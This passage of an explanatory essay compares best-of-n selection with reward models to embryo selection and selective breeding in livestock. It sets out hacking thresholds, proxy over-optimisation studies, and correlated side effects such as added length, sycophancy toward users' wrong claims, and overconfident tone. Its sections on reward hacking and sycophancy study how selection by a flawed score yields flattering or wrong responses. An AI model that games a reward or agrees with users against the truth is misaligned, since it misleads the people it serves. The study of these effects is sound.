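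This score's accuracy across all responses is about 0.73, well above the 0.5 in the earlier examples, where the outcome kept improving. But accuracy is an average over all candidates, and when n is large, the outcome depends on the few with the highest scores.

Making the misleading region smaller postpones the decline without preventing it:

| Share of responses with a misleading top score | Best n | Expected true value at best n | Worse than random from |
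|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | n = 14 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | n = 69 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | n = 693 |

The best n grows only with the square root of the improvement. A developer who makes misleading responses 50 times rarer can use about eight times as many candidates before the outcome starts to get worse.

### Rare errors in large batches

A scoring fault that rarely shows up in ordinary use can decide which response is selected from a large batch. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is unsound but contains something that earns it a higher score than any sound response. Best-of-n selects such a response whenever the batch contains one. The chance of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

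Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A developer who reads 100 random responses has a 90% chance of seeing no faulty ones. The fault becomes common only after selection, which is why Sriraman and Block's bound includes a factor of n.

Faulty responses do less harm if the reward model gives them ordinary scores. Among 1,000 candidates, a faulty response with a typical score has about the same small chance of being selected as any other typical response. At large n, the harm therefore depends on how often faulty responses get top scores.

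### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues analyze the turning point in general. Let v(u) be the average true value of responses at score percentile u. The hacking threshold is the n that solves:

∫ v(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The left side is proportional to the change in expected true value per extra candidate. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, because an extra candidate shifts probability from lower-scoring responses to higher-scoring ones. That percentile is the 78th for four candidates and the 99th for 100. At the threshold n, the value gained above that percentile equals the value lost below it. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the equation reduces to n(n + 1) = 19.5, so n is 3.94, which rounds to the four candidates in the table.

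Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true value, which is too broad, but it does hold if v(u) changes direction at most once. If true value rises with the score and then falls, the expected true value also rises and then falls as n grows, or falls from the start if the drop in true value comes early enough.

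When v(u) rises and falls more than once, the expected true value can do the same as n grows. Suppose responses between the 30th and 60th percentiles and between the 90th and 95th are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The expected true value rises until n = 2, falls until n = 7, rises again until n = 13 and then falls for good. A developer who stopped at the first decline would be right in this example, because the first peak is higher, but in other cases the later peak could be.

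Their tuning method, HedgeTune, uses data to solve the threshold equation. The developer collects a set of responses with both reward model scores and true scores, converts the reward model scores to percentiles, and replaces the integral with a sum over the responses. A standard numerical routine then finds the n at which the sum is zero. The method doesn't need the language model's probabilities, but it does need true scores, which are often expensive or unavailable. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model as the judge, which makes the threshold only as trustworthy as that judge.

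HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Lowering λ lets a developer keep a large batch but follow the score less closely. At the best λ, true value and score are uncorrelated on average among the candidates, when each candidate is weighted by its chance of being picked. Finding this λ is harder than finding the best n, because the distribution of selected responses has no simple formula.

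Best-of-Poisson always selects the top-scoring candidate but makes the batch size random, at one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Since μ need not be a whole number, the developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. If the scores are expressed as percentiles, the method comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest divergence possible at the same average score. This makes it nearly the most efficient way to raise the score, but it still has a hacking threshold because the score itself can be misleading.

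### The first measurements

In 2022, Gao and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the decline, using the gold reward model and smaller proxies described earlier. They collected 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of written instructions and used the gold model to label the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained the proxies on 90% of the pairs.

As n grew, the gold reward first rose and later fell. For best-of-n, the researchers fitted this curve:

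gold reward = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL

The gold reward of an unselected response is set to zero. The coefficient α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then checked that it still held in an experiment with up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the fall is very slow when the peak comes late. If the gold reward peaked at 1,000 candidates, it would not return to the unselected level until about 50 billion. The example with the worthless top 5% falls much faster, peaking at four candidates and dropping below the starting level at 14.

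Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked responses barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to the regression effect behind the winner's curse, and β mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why selection helps at small n but hurts at large n.

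The gold model made these measurements practical, but they show only where a proxy departs from the gold model, not where the gold model departs from what people want. Because of that second gap, actual quality could start to decline with fewer candidates than the measurements suggest.

### Experiments with Pythia reward models

In the first of their two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a Pythia model and deliberately reversed the relation between score and true value among the top responses. As intended, true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 candidates onward.

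In the second experiment, the proxies' errors arose from training. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold rewards. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs. They used labels that were either all correct or 25% wrong, to simulate disagreement between human judges, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. They then applied the selection methods to the responses for 800 of the prompts.

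In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as n grew, and this was more common with wrong labels and with less training data. In others, it fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. In a few, it fell or stayed flat at first and recovered at larger n, which the researchers call "reward grokking". Where there was a peak, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n increased.

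The proxies in this experiment were tiny by current standards, so their failure rate is a poor guide to that of modern reward models. The variety of shapes is more informative because it shows that proxies trained by the same procedure can have different hacking thresholds or none. A developer therefore can't assume that a value of n that worked for one reward model will work for another.

### Newer reward models

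*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with larger and more recent models. A Nemotron reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold rewards. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any n up to 8,192.

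This peak gain grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M and only 57.1% for a line in M. The growth is slow because 500 times as many comparisons raise √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the same pattern appeared with a somewhat looser fit.

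Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a selection argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so nobody using only those comparisons can expect to do better than picking the best of 2M responses. If gold rewards are normal, the expected best of 2M grows roughly as √(2 ln 2M), for the same reason that i(n) grows so slowly.

The earlier limit of √(2 × KL) standard deviations still holds, so the lower of the two limits applies. Since KL grows roughly as ln n, this suggests increasing n at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, because extra candidates beyond that mostly add risk.

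The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but they were skewed toward low values for all four prompts the researchers examined. Such a distribution usually has fewer very good responses than a normal one, so even selecting with a perfect score would gain less at large n than the normal formula predicts.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions with right and wrong answers. They show that a decline occurs if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, even without heavy tails or a sudden reversal.

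Suppose half of the answers are right and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 is right 69% of the time, but this falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. Among a few candidates, the top score usually belongs to a right answer because right answers score higher on average, but with enough candidates it usually belongs to a wrong one because wrong answers' scores vary more.

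Setting the approximate highest scores of the two groups equal gives the n at which wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | n* |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.25 | about 3,000 |
| 1.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

The other values are the same as in the example. The formula is rough because it ignores the share of answers that are right, but it shows that the turning point is sensitive to the difference in spread. A modest difference can put the turning point at seven candidates, and a slightly smaller one can move it beyond any practical number of candidates.

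Yano and colleagues also prove that going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Developers commonly test reward models on such pairs. Passing that threshold guarantees an improvement at n = 2, but the outcome at n = 1,000 depends on the highest scores that right and wrong answers receive, which the test doesn't measure.

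To see how real scores behave, the researchers used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, each with 10,000 responses from Brown and colleagues' dataset. They scored the responses with six recent reward models that rank near the top of a standard test, including four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, with one Skywork model as the main exception. Accuracy rose more slowly than coverage, and in some settings it leveled off or fell. Newer reward models have therefore not removed the problem, although these responses came from older language models.

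Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no true scores. A program fits two normal distributions to the scores of the candidates drawn so far and treats the group with the higher mean as the right answers. Once it has drawn at least 32 candidates, it stops if the lower group has the wider spread and n has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to the decline, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n on problems where the decline occurred, and used far fewer samples. On problems where accuracy kept rising, it brought no improvement. The rule can also mislead if wrong answers score higher on average, because the program then treats them as the right ones.

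### Why five or ten embryos are too few

A couple choosing among five or ten embryos is very unlikely to reach the point where more candidates make the outcome worse. This is an inference from the formula, since no child selected by a polygenic score has yet grown up.

Selecting among a few embryos yields only moderately high scores. The best of five averages 0.82 population standard deviations above the couple's mean, and the best of ten averages 1.09. If the parents' scores are average, about one adult in seven scores higher than the typical best of ten. Association studies include very many people with scores this high, so researchers would notice if those people were shorter than predicted. The best of 10,000 responses averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean response, and a reward model may have been trained on almost no examples that score so high.

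Extreme errors are also unlikely in a polygenic score because its error is largely a sum of many small, mostly independent mistakes in the weights, and such a sum is close to normally distributed. One misleading feature can push a response to the top of a reward model's ranking, but no single height variant can do that for an embryo.

With so few candidates, even a serious reversal among the top scores would do limited damage. In the example with worthless top responses, selecting among five is worse than picking at random only if more than 12% of candidates are in the misleading region. For ten, the threshold is about 6%. A laboratory fault that gave 1 embryo in 1,000 the top score would affect 0.5% of batches of five.

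The argument is weaker for couples whose scores are far from average, because their best embryo's score may fall outside the range of most of the measured population. It also covers only the trait that the score predicts, so an embryo that is a sound choice for height can still be a poor choice for another trait.

### Evidence for a larger n

If clinics could choose among 500 embryos, the highest-scoring one would score, on average, about 2.15 population standard deviations above the couple's mean. About 1 adult in 60 scores that far above the population average, so a large study could check whether the relation between score and trait is still linear at that level. Checking this within families would be harder, because only about 1 child in 850 scores that far above the average expected from the parents. Researchers would need DNA from a great many families and measurements of the trait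 in the children as adults.

A developer can collect the equivalent evidence in days, but it has to come from the responses that the reward model scores highest. Finding out whether the best of 1,000 is safe requires true scores for responses in roughly the top 0.1%, and a random sample of 1,000 contains about one of these. The developer could get a usable estimate by drawing 100,000 responses, ranking them with the reward model, and having people or a reliable test judge the top 100. If those responses are no better than the ones just below them, further candidates waste computing time, and if they are worse, the developer should reduce n.

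## Traits that change without being selected in embryos and livestock

A couple who choose an embryo for its height score also get the rest of its genome. If the score correlates with a second trait, the chosen embryos will differ from the others in that trait on average, although nobody selected for it. Geneticists call this a correlated response.

### How far an unselected trait moves

The derivation is the same as for the gain, with the second trait in place of the wanted one. If the second trait's average value rises or falls in a straight line with the score, selection changes it by:

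correlated response = i(n) × ρ × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the second trait among the candidates, and σ is the standard deviation of the second trait. When the second trait is the one the chooser wants, ρ equals r and the formula gives the gain. Selection raises the second trait if ρ is positive and lowers it if ρ is negative. The table assumes that the score has an accuracy of 0.5 for the wanted trait and a correlation of −0.1 with another trait.

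| Candidates (n) | Gain in the wanted trait (SD) | Change in the other trait (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.77 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | −0.32 |

Both columns are proportional to i(n), so the side effect is one-fifth of the gain at every n. A more accurate score often increases both the gain and the side effect, because it captures more of the variants that the two traits share.

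The ratio is constant only if the traits are linearly related, and real side effects can be more abrupt. Turkey breeders selected for body weight until the males were too heavy to mate without injuring the hens. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998), a review of more than 100 studies, reports that breeders then switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight.

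### Why traits are correlated

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, a variant that changes appetite could affect both body weight and blood pressure. Variants that affect different traits can also lie close together on a chromosome, so parents usually pass them on together, which is called linkage.

The genetic correlation between two traits measures the net relationship between genetic effects on them across the whole genome. It is positive if the variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. It can be zero even when the traits share many variants, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

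*SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* describes a simulation of dairy breeding over 50 generations. The average genetic value for fertility rose from 244 to 689 on the simulation's scale when the variants that raised milk yield also raised fertility, and fell from −153 to −412 when those variants lowered fertility.

Breeders usually write the correlated response in terms of the genetic correlation. Rauw and colleagues give this version for animals ranked by their own performance:

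correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r_g × σ₂

Here, i is the selection intensity, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, r_g is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. The product h₁ × h₂ × r_g replaces ρ.

The correlation that a farmer can observe between two traits may have the opposite sign from the genetic one, because it also reflects the environment:

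observed correlation = h₁ × h₂ × r_g + e₁ × e₂ × r_e

Here e₁ and e₂ are the square roots of the shares of variance that genes do not explain, and r_e is the correlation between the environmental influences on the two traits. Suppose heritability is 30% for milk yield and 4% for fertility, and the two traits have a genetic correlation of −0.3. If good feeding raises both traits a little, giving an environmental correlation of 0.1, the observed correlation is about +0.05. High-yielding cows would then conceive slightly more easily, but breeding from them would lower the herd's fertility.

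### Estimates for embryos

Few estimates have been published for specific pairs of human traits. According to one from 2021, choosing the embryo with the highest score for educational attainment out of ten would raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, or about one extra case for every 625 couples. The same choice would add about half a year of schooling on average if the parents have European ancestry.

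Under the liability threshold model, this increase corresponds to a shift of only 0.06 standard deviations in liability. A correlation of about 0.04 between the education score and bipolar liability among the embryos is enough to produce it. The formula then gives the outcome for other numbers of embryos:

| Embryos | Gain in schooling | Risk of bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 1.00% |
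| Best of 5 | 0.40 years | 1.12% |
| Best of 10 | 0.53 years | 1.16% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1.12 years | 1.36% |

Liability grows at the same rate as schooling. The risk grows slightly faster, because each further shift moves more people across the threshold than the last.

A couple could also look at the embryos' bipolar scores and exclude the worst. This would only partly solve the problem, because the bipolar score is less accurate than the education score, and the couple would sometimes have to give up the embryo with the best education score.

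Lencz and colleagues simulated how selecting against one disease changes the risk of another. They took a million couples with five embryos each, chose the embryo with the lowest risk score for the first disease, and assumed that each score explained 10% of the variance in liability. The table gives the increase in the risk of the second disease, which has the same prevalence as the first.

| Prevalence | Genetic correlation −0.1 | Genetic correlation −0.3 |
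|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6% (0.06 points) | 22% (0.22 points) |
| 5% | about 6% (0.3 points) | 16% (0.8 points) |
| 20% | about 3.5% (0.7 points) | 11% (2.2 points) |

At a prevalence of 5%, the same choice cuts the risk of the first disease by about half, or 2.5 percentage points. So even with a correlation of −0.3, the choice prevents about three times as much disease as it causes, if the two diseases are equally serious. The most negative correlation that Lencz and colleagues found in a public database was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease. They describe negative correlations between diseases as uncommon and usually near −0.1.

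Selecting against one disease also lowers the risk of another if the two have a positive genetic correlation. With a correlation of +0.3 and a prevalence of 5%, the same calculation gives a 15% lower risk of the second disease. So a couple who screen for a disease are more likely to get a helpful side effect than a harmful one.

Karavani and colleagues cite studies in which IQ has a negative genetic correlation with most psychiatric disorders but a positive one with autism and anorexia. They conclude that choosing an embryo for a higher IQ score would raise the child's risk of both conditions. They point to the health problems of farm animals as a reason to take such effects seriously.

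### A search for harmful effects of a cognitive score

In 2026, researchers at a company that sells embryo screening published evidence against this concern. They compared a new score for cognitive ability with 20 psychological outcomes in more than 5,600 American children aged 9 and 10. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), fewer psychotic-like symptoms and fewer behavior problems. They also had slightly fewer autistic symptoms, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing 20 outcomes.

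The researchers then tested the score against 19 common diseases in up to 17,661 sets of British siblings. Siblings with higher scores tended to have less heart and metabolic disease. Only the result for high blood pressure was statistically clear, and the researchers found no substantial harmful effect for any disease.

All the authors work for the company and own shares in it. They withheld the method for building the score as a trade secret, and the journal published the paper over the objection of one of its three reviewers. Other researchers therefore cannot check the score's reported accuracy. But the authors repeated their analyses with a score built from published data and reached similar conclusions, so the finding of no large side effects does not depend only on the secret method.

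The study's design limits its conclusions more than the secrecy does. The study compared psychological outcomes between children from different families, not between siblings. Differences between the children's homes, which would not exist between a couple's embryos, could therefore hide a harmful genetic effect.

The children were also too young for some of the outcomes that matter most, such as bipolar disorder and anorexia, which usually begin in adolescence or later. A questionnaire about autistic symptoms in ordinary children measures something different from a diagnosis of autism, so the slightly favorable result is compatible with the positive genetic correlation between IQ and diagnosed autism.

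For rare diseases, even a sibling study of this size has little chance of finding a modest effect. If a disease affects 1% of people, 17,661 pairs of siblings include about 350 cases. If the cognitive score raised liability to such a disease as much as the education score is thought to raise liability to bipolar disorder, a rough calculation suggests the study would detect the effect one time in ten at best. The study had 461 cases of Alzheimer's disease, but most participants were younger than the age at which it usually appears.

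The study offers an argument that could extend to outcomes it did not measure. Across the 20 psychological outcomes, the score's associations were nearly proportional to those of the children's tested ability, as one would expect if the score affected the outcomes mainly through ability. If so, parents could learn about the likely side effects from decades of research on people with high ability. But a good fit across 20 common outcomes does not rule out an exception among the many others, such as a rare disorder that shares a few variants with ability.

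The study is good evidence against large effects on common childhood symptoms. It is much weaker evidence about uncommon adult disorders, where it could miss a relative increase of 10% or 20%.

### Legs, hearts and immunity in poultry

In livestock, correlated responses can become large when selection continues for many generations. Broilers, or chickens raised for meat, grew about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams a day in 1996. Selection accounts for most of the increase.

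Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment comparing a 1991 commercial strain with a line descended from 1957 birds and bred at random since then.

| | 1957 line | 1991 commercial strain |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 42 days | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Had abnormal cartilage in the shinbone | 1.2% | 47.5% |

After the third week, most deaths in the commercial strain involved sudden collapse, leg problems or ascites (fluid buildup in the abdomen). The two lines came from different populations, so some of the difference between them may have existed before 1957. At roughly one generation a year, the comparison covers about 34 generations.

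The heart problems plausibly arise because fast-growing broilers need more oxygen but have smaller hearts and lungs relative to their bodies. Ascites was once a disease of chickens raised at high altitude, where oxygen is scarce, but since about 1980 it has also appeared in flocks at sea level.

The side effects depended on which trait breeders selected. In one experiment, 28% of male birds from a line selected for body weight had severe cartilage defects, compared with 3% from a line selected for needing less feed per kilogram of growth. Mortality was 7.4% in the first line and 2.0% in the second. Both traits make meat cheaper to produce, so a breeder who had measured the birds' leg health could have chosen the less harmful one.

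Resistance to disease declined too. When researchers infected turkeys with the bacterium that causes fowl cholera, 72% of a line selected for weight died, compared with 44% of an unselected line. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selection for fast growth had a large negative effect on immune function in poultry, and suggests that selected animals devote so much of their resources to production that they have too little left for other demands.

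This explanation implies that the harm depends partly on food. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection* describes a model in which an animal divides the energy from its food between production and maintaining its body. The animal can produce more without taking energy away from maintenance only if it can eat more. The same genetic change can therefore harm animals on one farm but not on another.

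Some health problems in livestock come partly from inbreeding, not from correlated responses alone. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) attribute a number of genetic defects in beef cattle, sheep and pigs to selection for growth combined with inbreeding. Inbreeding makes an animal more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. A couple choosing among their own embryos does not increase that risk.

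### Fertility in dairy cows

The best-documented case is the fertility of American Holsteins, the cows that produce most of the country's milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield rose from 6,309 kg per cow in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days.

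Changes in farming are unlikely to have caused the two trends, judging by a herd of Holsteins at the University of Minnesota. Since 1964, the university has kept one group without any selection and managed it in the same way as a group selected for milk. Milk yield and pregnancy rate stayed level in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trends.

Before DNA testing, American Holstein bulls averaged about seven years old when their offspring were born, and cows about four, according to figures in *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*. That makes an average generation 5.5 years, so the 40 years covered about seven generations. Fertility therefore worsened by roughly four days per generation, which a farmer could easily overlook because individual cows differ by much more.

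Ma and colleagues also compared the genomes of the two groups. Selection had changed about 40% of the genome, and 198 genes with known roles in fertility lie in or near the changed regions. Regions this large would contain some fertility genes by chance. The stronger evidence is that variants in these regions had more sharply opposed effects on milk and pregnancy rate than variants in the genome as a whole.

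Earlier selection experiments, which Rauw and colleagues collected, gave less consistent results:

| Experiment | Observations | Days from calving to conception, selected cows | Unselected cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holsteins, 20 years | 20 | 217 | 74 |
| Jerseys, 17 years | 1,056 | 110 | 99 |
| Holsteins, 16 years | 625 | no significant difference in trend | |

The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, so the Jersey result is probably a better guide to the typical effect. Experiments are likely to differ in this way when the genetic correlation is modest. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites correlations of −0.15 to −0.37 between protein yield and several measures of fertility. With a correlation of −0.18, raising protein yield by five genetic standard deviations would lower fertility by about 0.9 genetic standard deviations.

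Fertility is also hard to monitor, since genes explain only about 2% to 4% of the differences in fertility between cows. Breeders can learn almost nothing about a cow's genes from her own record, so they need records from many daughters to judge a bull. The United States did not begin genetic evaluation of pregnancy rates until 2003, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes*. It added conception rates in 2010.

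The decline reversed once breeders gave weight to fertility. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that pregnancy rates have risen since 2000. Better management, including hormone programs that set the time of insemination, accounts for part of the improvement, but genes make a clear difference under the same management. In one comparison, cows in the top quarter for genetic fertility conceived 30 to 36 days earlier than those in the bottom quarter, a gap about as large as the breed's decline over 40 years.

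Milk production did not have to fall for this to happen. Cole reports in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that the rate of genetic gain in protein yield almost doubled for Holstein bulls after DNA-based selection began in 2009. With a genetic correlation of −0.2 or −0.3, many animals are still good at both traits, and breeders can find them by measuring both. Ma and colleagues also found no variants that selection had eliminated completely, so breeders still had the ones they needed.

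The evidence of recovery is less clear for broilers. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch platform for agricultural education, describes a shift toward health and reproduction in the breeding of all farm animals since about 2000, but a change in breeding goals does not by itself show that broilers' legs and hearts have recovered.

A couple choosing an embryo selects only once, and among siblings, who vary less than a whole breed does. The side effects for their child should therefore be closer to the change from one generation of breeding than from seven or 34. But parents who learn of a side effect when their child is 20 can no longer choose a different embryo, whereas dairy breeders could correct their mistake in the next generation of calves.

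## Qualities that change without being selected in language model responses

A developer who keeps the response with the highest reward also changes every other quality that correlates with the reward. Suppose reward and length have a correlation of 0.4 among responses to the same prompt, and length has a standard deviation of 80 tokens. The selection intensity for best-of-16 is 1.77, so the correlated-response formula gives an average increase in length of 1.77 × 0.4 × 80, or about 57 tokens, whether or not the extra words help the reader.

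That calculation assumes that length rises in a straight line with reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version that doesn't:

change in quality g = n × Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹)

Here u is the response's reward percentile, and the covariance is taken over the reference model's possible responses to the prompt. With 100 candidates, uⁿ⁻¹ is 0.37 for a response at the 99th percentile and 0.006 for one at the 95th. The change therefore depends almost entirely on how common the quality is among the responses with the very highest rewards.

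### Length

Early reward models strongly favored long responses. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons and found that reward correlated with length at 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn higher rewards, and its average answer to general questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among responses of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

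Another experiment used length as the best-of-n score, keeping the longest of eight responses. Other language models then compared that response with an ordinary one.

| Task | Ordinary response | Longest of 8 | Win rate of the longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 tokens | 141 tokens | 48% |
| Technical questions | 203 tokens | 249 tokens | 57% |
| Conversations | 59 tokens | 117 tokens | 52% |

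Only the result for technical questions differed clearly from 50%. The table also allows a rough estimate of how much selecting by reward would change length. Under the straight-line assumption, the change equals the correlation times the change from selecting on length directly. For general questions, that is 0.72 × 41, or about 30 extra tokens.

Newer reward models favor longer responses much less. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 512 prompts with 64 responses each. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's correlations, again assuming a standard deviation of 80 tokens.

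| Reward model | Correlation of reward and length within a prompt | Expected change at best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +31 tokens |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | +25 tokens |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | +16 tokens |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | +12 tokens |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −11 tokens |

Some developers of reward models have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and had a language model pad them from about 170 words to 480. The old DeBERTa model ranked correct solutions above wrong answers more often when the solutions were padded. Several newer models did so less often, so a short wrong answer could outrank a long correct one.

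### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether best-of-n increases it. They selected responses with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. In one test, they asked for feedback on a poem or an argument and measured how much more positive the feedback became when the user claimed to like the text.

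According to the online summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, this biased feedback increased with selection, but other forms of sycophancy decreased. The researchers also created a second score by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. Best-of-n with the ordinary score gave less truthful responses than best-of-n with the second score, so selecting on the ordinary score gave up some truthfulness even where sycophancy fell.

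Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward. With best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a large increase on some of them. The size of the shift also depends on the reference model, because best-of-n can select an agreeing response only if that model generates one.

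Current reward models still often favor a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model favored the correct answer when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

It is less clear that human raters are to blame. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons by paid raters and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response the rater chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. But agreeing with the user is often appropriate, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by whether the user's claim was valid. In three sets of human comparisons, raters chose the more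 agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The exceptions depended on who was judging. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. A developer who trains on data like Chatbot Arena's should expect more flattery from best-of-n than one who trains on data like Community Alignment's.

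### Formatting and confident tone

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of reward models and chatbot judges with those of three human raters per pair. The models chose the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time. If half of a language model's drafts contained lists and the same preference held between separate drafts, best-of-two selection would raise the share of lists from 50% to 70%.

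People also preferred the structured versions, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed in more than half of the pairs. Across all five features tested, the feature's average correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

Reward models also give higher scores to answers with a confident tone. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When only the correct answer had the phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Best-of-n with such a reward model will tend to discard drafts that express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

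### Qualities people want in moderation

People want some length, structure, agreement and confidence, but the right amount depends on the prompt. The 57 extra tokens in the opening example would improve a response that leaves out a step but make a complete one worse. A reward model that ignored length would also be wrong, because it would not distinguish a full answer from a fragment.

A vague sentence is harder to prove wrong than a specific one, so a rater may mark it down less, but the reader gains nothing from the vagueness. Unnecessary jargon can similarly make a response look expert without making it more useful. The developer wants qualities like these to have a zero or negative correlation with reward. By contrast, reward should rise with length or agreement until the response has enough, then fall, and a single correlation can't show whether it does.

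### When a small bonus decides the winner

A weak preference can become the main reason a response is selected once the candidates are equal in other respects. Suppose a good answer makes five points, and each draft includes each point with probability one half. The reward is the number of points included plus a length bonus of 0.1 per 80 tokens, where 80 tokens is one standard deviation of length. Length is unrelated to the number of points.

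In this example, length has a correlation of 0.09 with reward, similar to the correlations for the newer reward models above, and so accounts for less than 1% of the variance in reward. From a few drafts, best-of-n usually selects the one with the most points. But 1 draft in 32 contains all five points, so a batch of 1,000 contains about 31 complete answers, and best-of-n selects the longest of them.

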